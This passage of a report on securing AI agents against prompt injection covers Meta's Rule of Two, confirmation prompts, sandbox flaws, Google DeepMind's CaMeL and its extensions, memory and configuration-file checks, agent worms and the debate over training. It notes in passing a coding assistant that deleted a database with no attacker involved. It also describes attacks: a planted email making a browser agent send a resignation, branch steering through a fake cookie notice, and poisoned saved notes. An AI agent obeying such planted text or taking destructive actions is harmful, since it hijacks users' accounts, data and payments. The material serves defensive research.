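The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers changes such as deleting a file or making a payment. In Meta's example of an email assistant, the operator can restrict it to messages from trusted senders, keep it away from real data, or let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's details would have to ask before it books anything. An agent can also change its configuration partway through, for instance by browsing the web and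 then losing its outside connection before it opens internal files.

The rule limits only the worst outcomes. Meta says it doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answer, and that some useful products won't satisfy it, such as background agents with nobody present to approve their actions.

The protection that approval gives also depends on how carefully people read the requests. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an injection that an automated attacker found. The user asked the browser agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI designs its agents to request confirmation before sending an email or completing a purchase. Most people would notice a resignation on a confirmation screen, but they could easily miss one wrong digit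 in an account number, especially after approving 50 harmless requests.

A sandbox limits access to files and networks regardless of what the model outputs, and it doesn't rely on anyone paying attention. However, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits outgoing email, an injected prompt can still make the model send sensitive data in a plausible message.

The boundary itself can also have flaws. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes one in OpenAI's Codex CLI, where the agent's own output could redefine the edge of its sandbox. The coding tool Cursor ran commands on an approved list without asking, and an attacker could make those commands do something harmful by tampering with the environment in which they ran. Developers can fix such flaws like any other software bug.

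### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design from Google DeepMind, lets an agent use untrusted text without letting that text determine the agent's actions. It develops Willison's 2023 proposal to have one model plan and a separate one read the untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in a team channel and send him a message about a meeting at 3pm. The planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message. An ordinary program called an interpreter then runs it. To extract the address, the interpreter calls the second model, which reads the channel but has no tools. The second model returns a value, which the interpreter stores without showing it to the planning model.

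The planner fixes which tools run, in what order and under what conditions, before the system reads any third-party text. An instruction planted in that text can still mislead the model that reads it, but it can't add a step to the plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this guarantee control flow integrity in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Unlike a trained refusal, it doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is.

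The attacker could still make the second model return a false address for Bob. CaMeL addresses this by recording where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a short policy program checks these records and allows or refuses the call. Someone has to write the policies, and this can be difficult. For example, a policy that refuses every address taken from the channel would stop the attack but also block the user's request.

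He et al. measured the downside on AgentDojo. This benchmark covers four areas, including banking and travel booking, and has more than 900 combinations of user tasks and attackers' goals, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). A program then checks what the agent did in the simulated accounts. The table shows average results for Qwen3-4B over five fixed attacks.

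| Defence | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 44% | 62% |
| PromptGuard | 10% | 26% | 64% |
| PIGuard | 3% | 34% | 64% |
| CaMeL | 2% | 37% | 58% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 58% | 65% |

Without an attack, CaMeL completed 56 of 97 tasks, four fewer than the unprotected agent. On Llama-8B, it completed one more than the unprotected agent. PIPETTE did better than CaMeL on every measure in the table, but an adaptive attacker can search for wording that defeats PIPETTE's training. The attacker cannot add a step to CaMeL's plan with any wording.

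The remaining 2% does not necessarily mean that the guarantee failed. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a case involving an alternative system called TACIT. A user asked for hotel A, but an attacker had planted a recommendation for hotel B in the hotel reviews. The agent booked hotel A but quoted the reviews to the user, and AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack. TACIT tracks values much as CaMeL does but doesn't need a separate planner, and it completed a similar share of tasks.

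Results on AgentDojo probably understate how much CaMeL reduces agents' performance in general, because the benchmark's tasks are short and fairly predictable, with plans that average about five tool calls. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planner has to prepare for pop-ups, missing buttons and failed clicks without seeing any of them. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. A request such as "set this up as the guide describes" is harder still, because the necessary steps are in text that the planner is not allowed to read.

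An attacker can also exploit each branch of the plan. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan already includes a step to close any cookie notice, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site, even though no new step has entered the plan and the guarantee holds. The researchers tried two defences, checking the screen against the page's code and asking a second model, and found ways around both.

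CaMeL checks each tool call just before it happens, so an agent may do most of a long job before CaMeL blocks the last step. An extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeLoT, maps every route the plan could take and checks them all before anything runs. For example, a company might require approval before its security agent disconnects a computer from the network. If one route lacks the approval, CaMeLoT shows the planner where, and the planner revises the plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT will sometimes reject a safe plan.

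### Checks on memories and configuration files

Limits that apply to one session can fail when text passes into the next. Meta's rule lets an operator split a risky job between two sessions, because the second starts with a fresh context window. But if the agent reads a stranger's page in the first session and saves a note about it, the second session may load that note alongside private data. An operator who uses the rule should therefore treat a saved note as untrusted input unless its source is known. CaMeL has the same weakness if the software loads saved notes into the planner's context, because a planted note can then influence the plan from the start.

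A check on memory writes is meant to stop injected text before it is saved. When the model generates a request to save something, the surrounding program can hold the request and show it to the user, as Johann Rehberger advised OpenAI to do. The program can also block all saves once the session has included outside text. Blocking is safer but less useful, since people often want an assistant to remember what it learned from a document. A compromise is to save each note with a record of its source and prevent notes from strangers from influencing decisions about payments, recipients or files.

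Recording where a saved note came from is more reliable than checking its content, because a planted false fact contains no command to detect. Saving only a summary helped in the *Zombie Agents* tests, but a summary can still preserve a false fact.

Configuration files are easier to protect because an agent seldom needs to change them. The operator can make them read-only for the agent's account, so that only the owner, working outside that account, can edit them. The software can also store a fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from its contents, and block startup if the file no longer matches. Neither measure relies on the model's judgement, and nor did the sandbox that stopped AgentWorm when written rules often failed.

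File protection also addresses a case that the evidence on training doesn't cover. Wallace and colleagues assumed that an attacker can't write to AGENTS.md, so GPT-5.6's results don't show how it would respond to a worm already in such a file. But the protection has to cover every file that the software loads automatically, and Zha and Wang found that there can be many.

### Stopping the text from travelling

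The Rule of Two protects less against worms than against data theft. A worm can spread through an agent that reads strangers' messages and sends messages of its own, and the rule allows such an agent as long as it has no access to anything sensitive. The rule would still limit what the worm could do in each agent it reached.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) offers a stronger barrier for groups of agents that give each other tasks. It extends CaMeL so that untrusted data can't enter the written instructions that one agent's planner receives from another. The receiving agent can still process the data through its own reading model. A worm in a web page could therefore pass between agents as data, but no planner would read it as an instruction. If a plan includes a choice between two instructions, untrusted data can still affect which one the next agent receives, but it can't add a new one. All the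 agents must use the same design, so this protection suits a company's own system better than a network of agents with unrelated owners.

Elsewhere, defenders have to detect the copying or the request for it, as Virtual Donkey and the warning paragraph in *Mind Viruses* do. Both are easy to add, but neither has been tested against an attacker with the resources that Nasr and colleagues used.

### Whether training can make the risk acceptable

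Security specialists disagree about whether prompt injection is a permanent weakness of language models or a failure rate that training can reduce to an acceptable level. *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, published in June 2026 by the non-profit security foundation OWASP, takes the first view. According to Help Net Security's summary, the root cause is architectural, because nothing in a model reliably separates commands from other text. David C of the NCSC takes a similar view and tells organisations to plan for the remaining risk and, if they can't tolerate it, to consider not using a language model for that job.

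OpenAI has the most evidence for the second view, but it wrote in its post on Atlas that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. It argues that developers can keep reducing the danger by finding attacks before attackers do and training against them. OpenAI doesn't rely on training alone, and its *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. Both sides expect some attacks to succeed, and they differ mainly on how much to rely on the model's training.

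Nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore injected text, because it reads that text and its instructions as a single stream of tokens. The broken defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* support this argument. But this structure doesn't determine how often a well-trained model will fail. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 share it, yet their results on the same kinds of attack are very different.

OWASP's count of incidents is also weaker evidence than it first appears. The report links prompt injection to six of the ten risks in OWASP's list for agents, but this counts categories rather than attacks. Several incidents that Help Net Security describes had other causes, including a tampered software package and a coding assistant that deleted a database with no attacker involved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP's separate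 list for language model applications, published in August 2026, again ranks prompt injection first, although few incidents are on record.

The training results show a large fall in failures against the attacks that OpenAI tried, most of them from its own attacker, but they don't establish the failure rate against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Wallace and colleagues themselves call robustness "far from solved". David C expects overconfidence to have consequences like those of SQL injection, where developers adopted safer defaults only after a decade of break-ins.

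The acceptable rate of successful injections also depends on the attack. Suppose a trained model obeys one injection in 2,000, or 0.05%. OpenAI measured this rate for direct injections, so it is only an illustration here. A worm that reaches ten new agents from each infected one would have an R of 0.005 and die out almost at once. But an attacker who got the same text in front of a million agents would hijack about 500 of them. If those agents could make payments, the operator would need a payment limit that holds even when the model fails.
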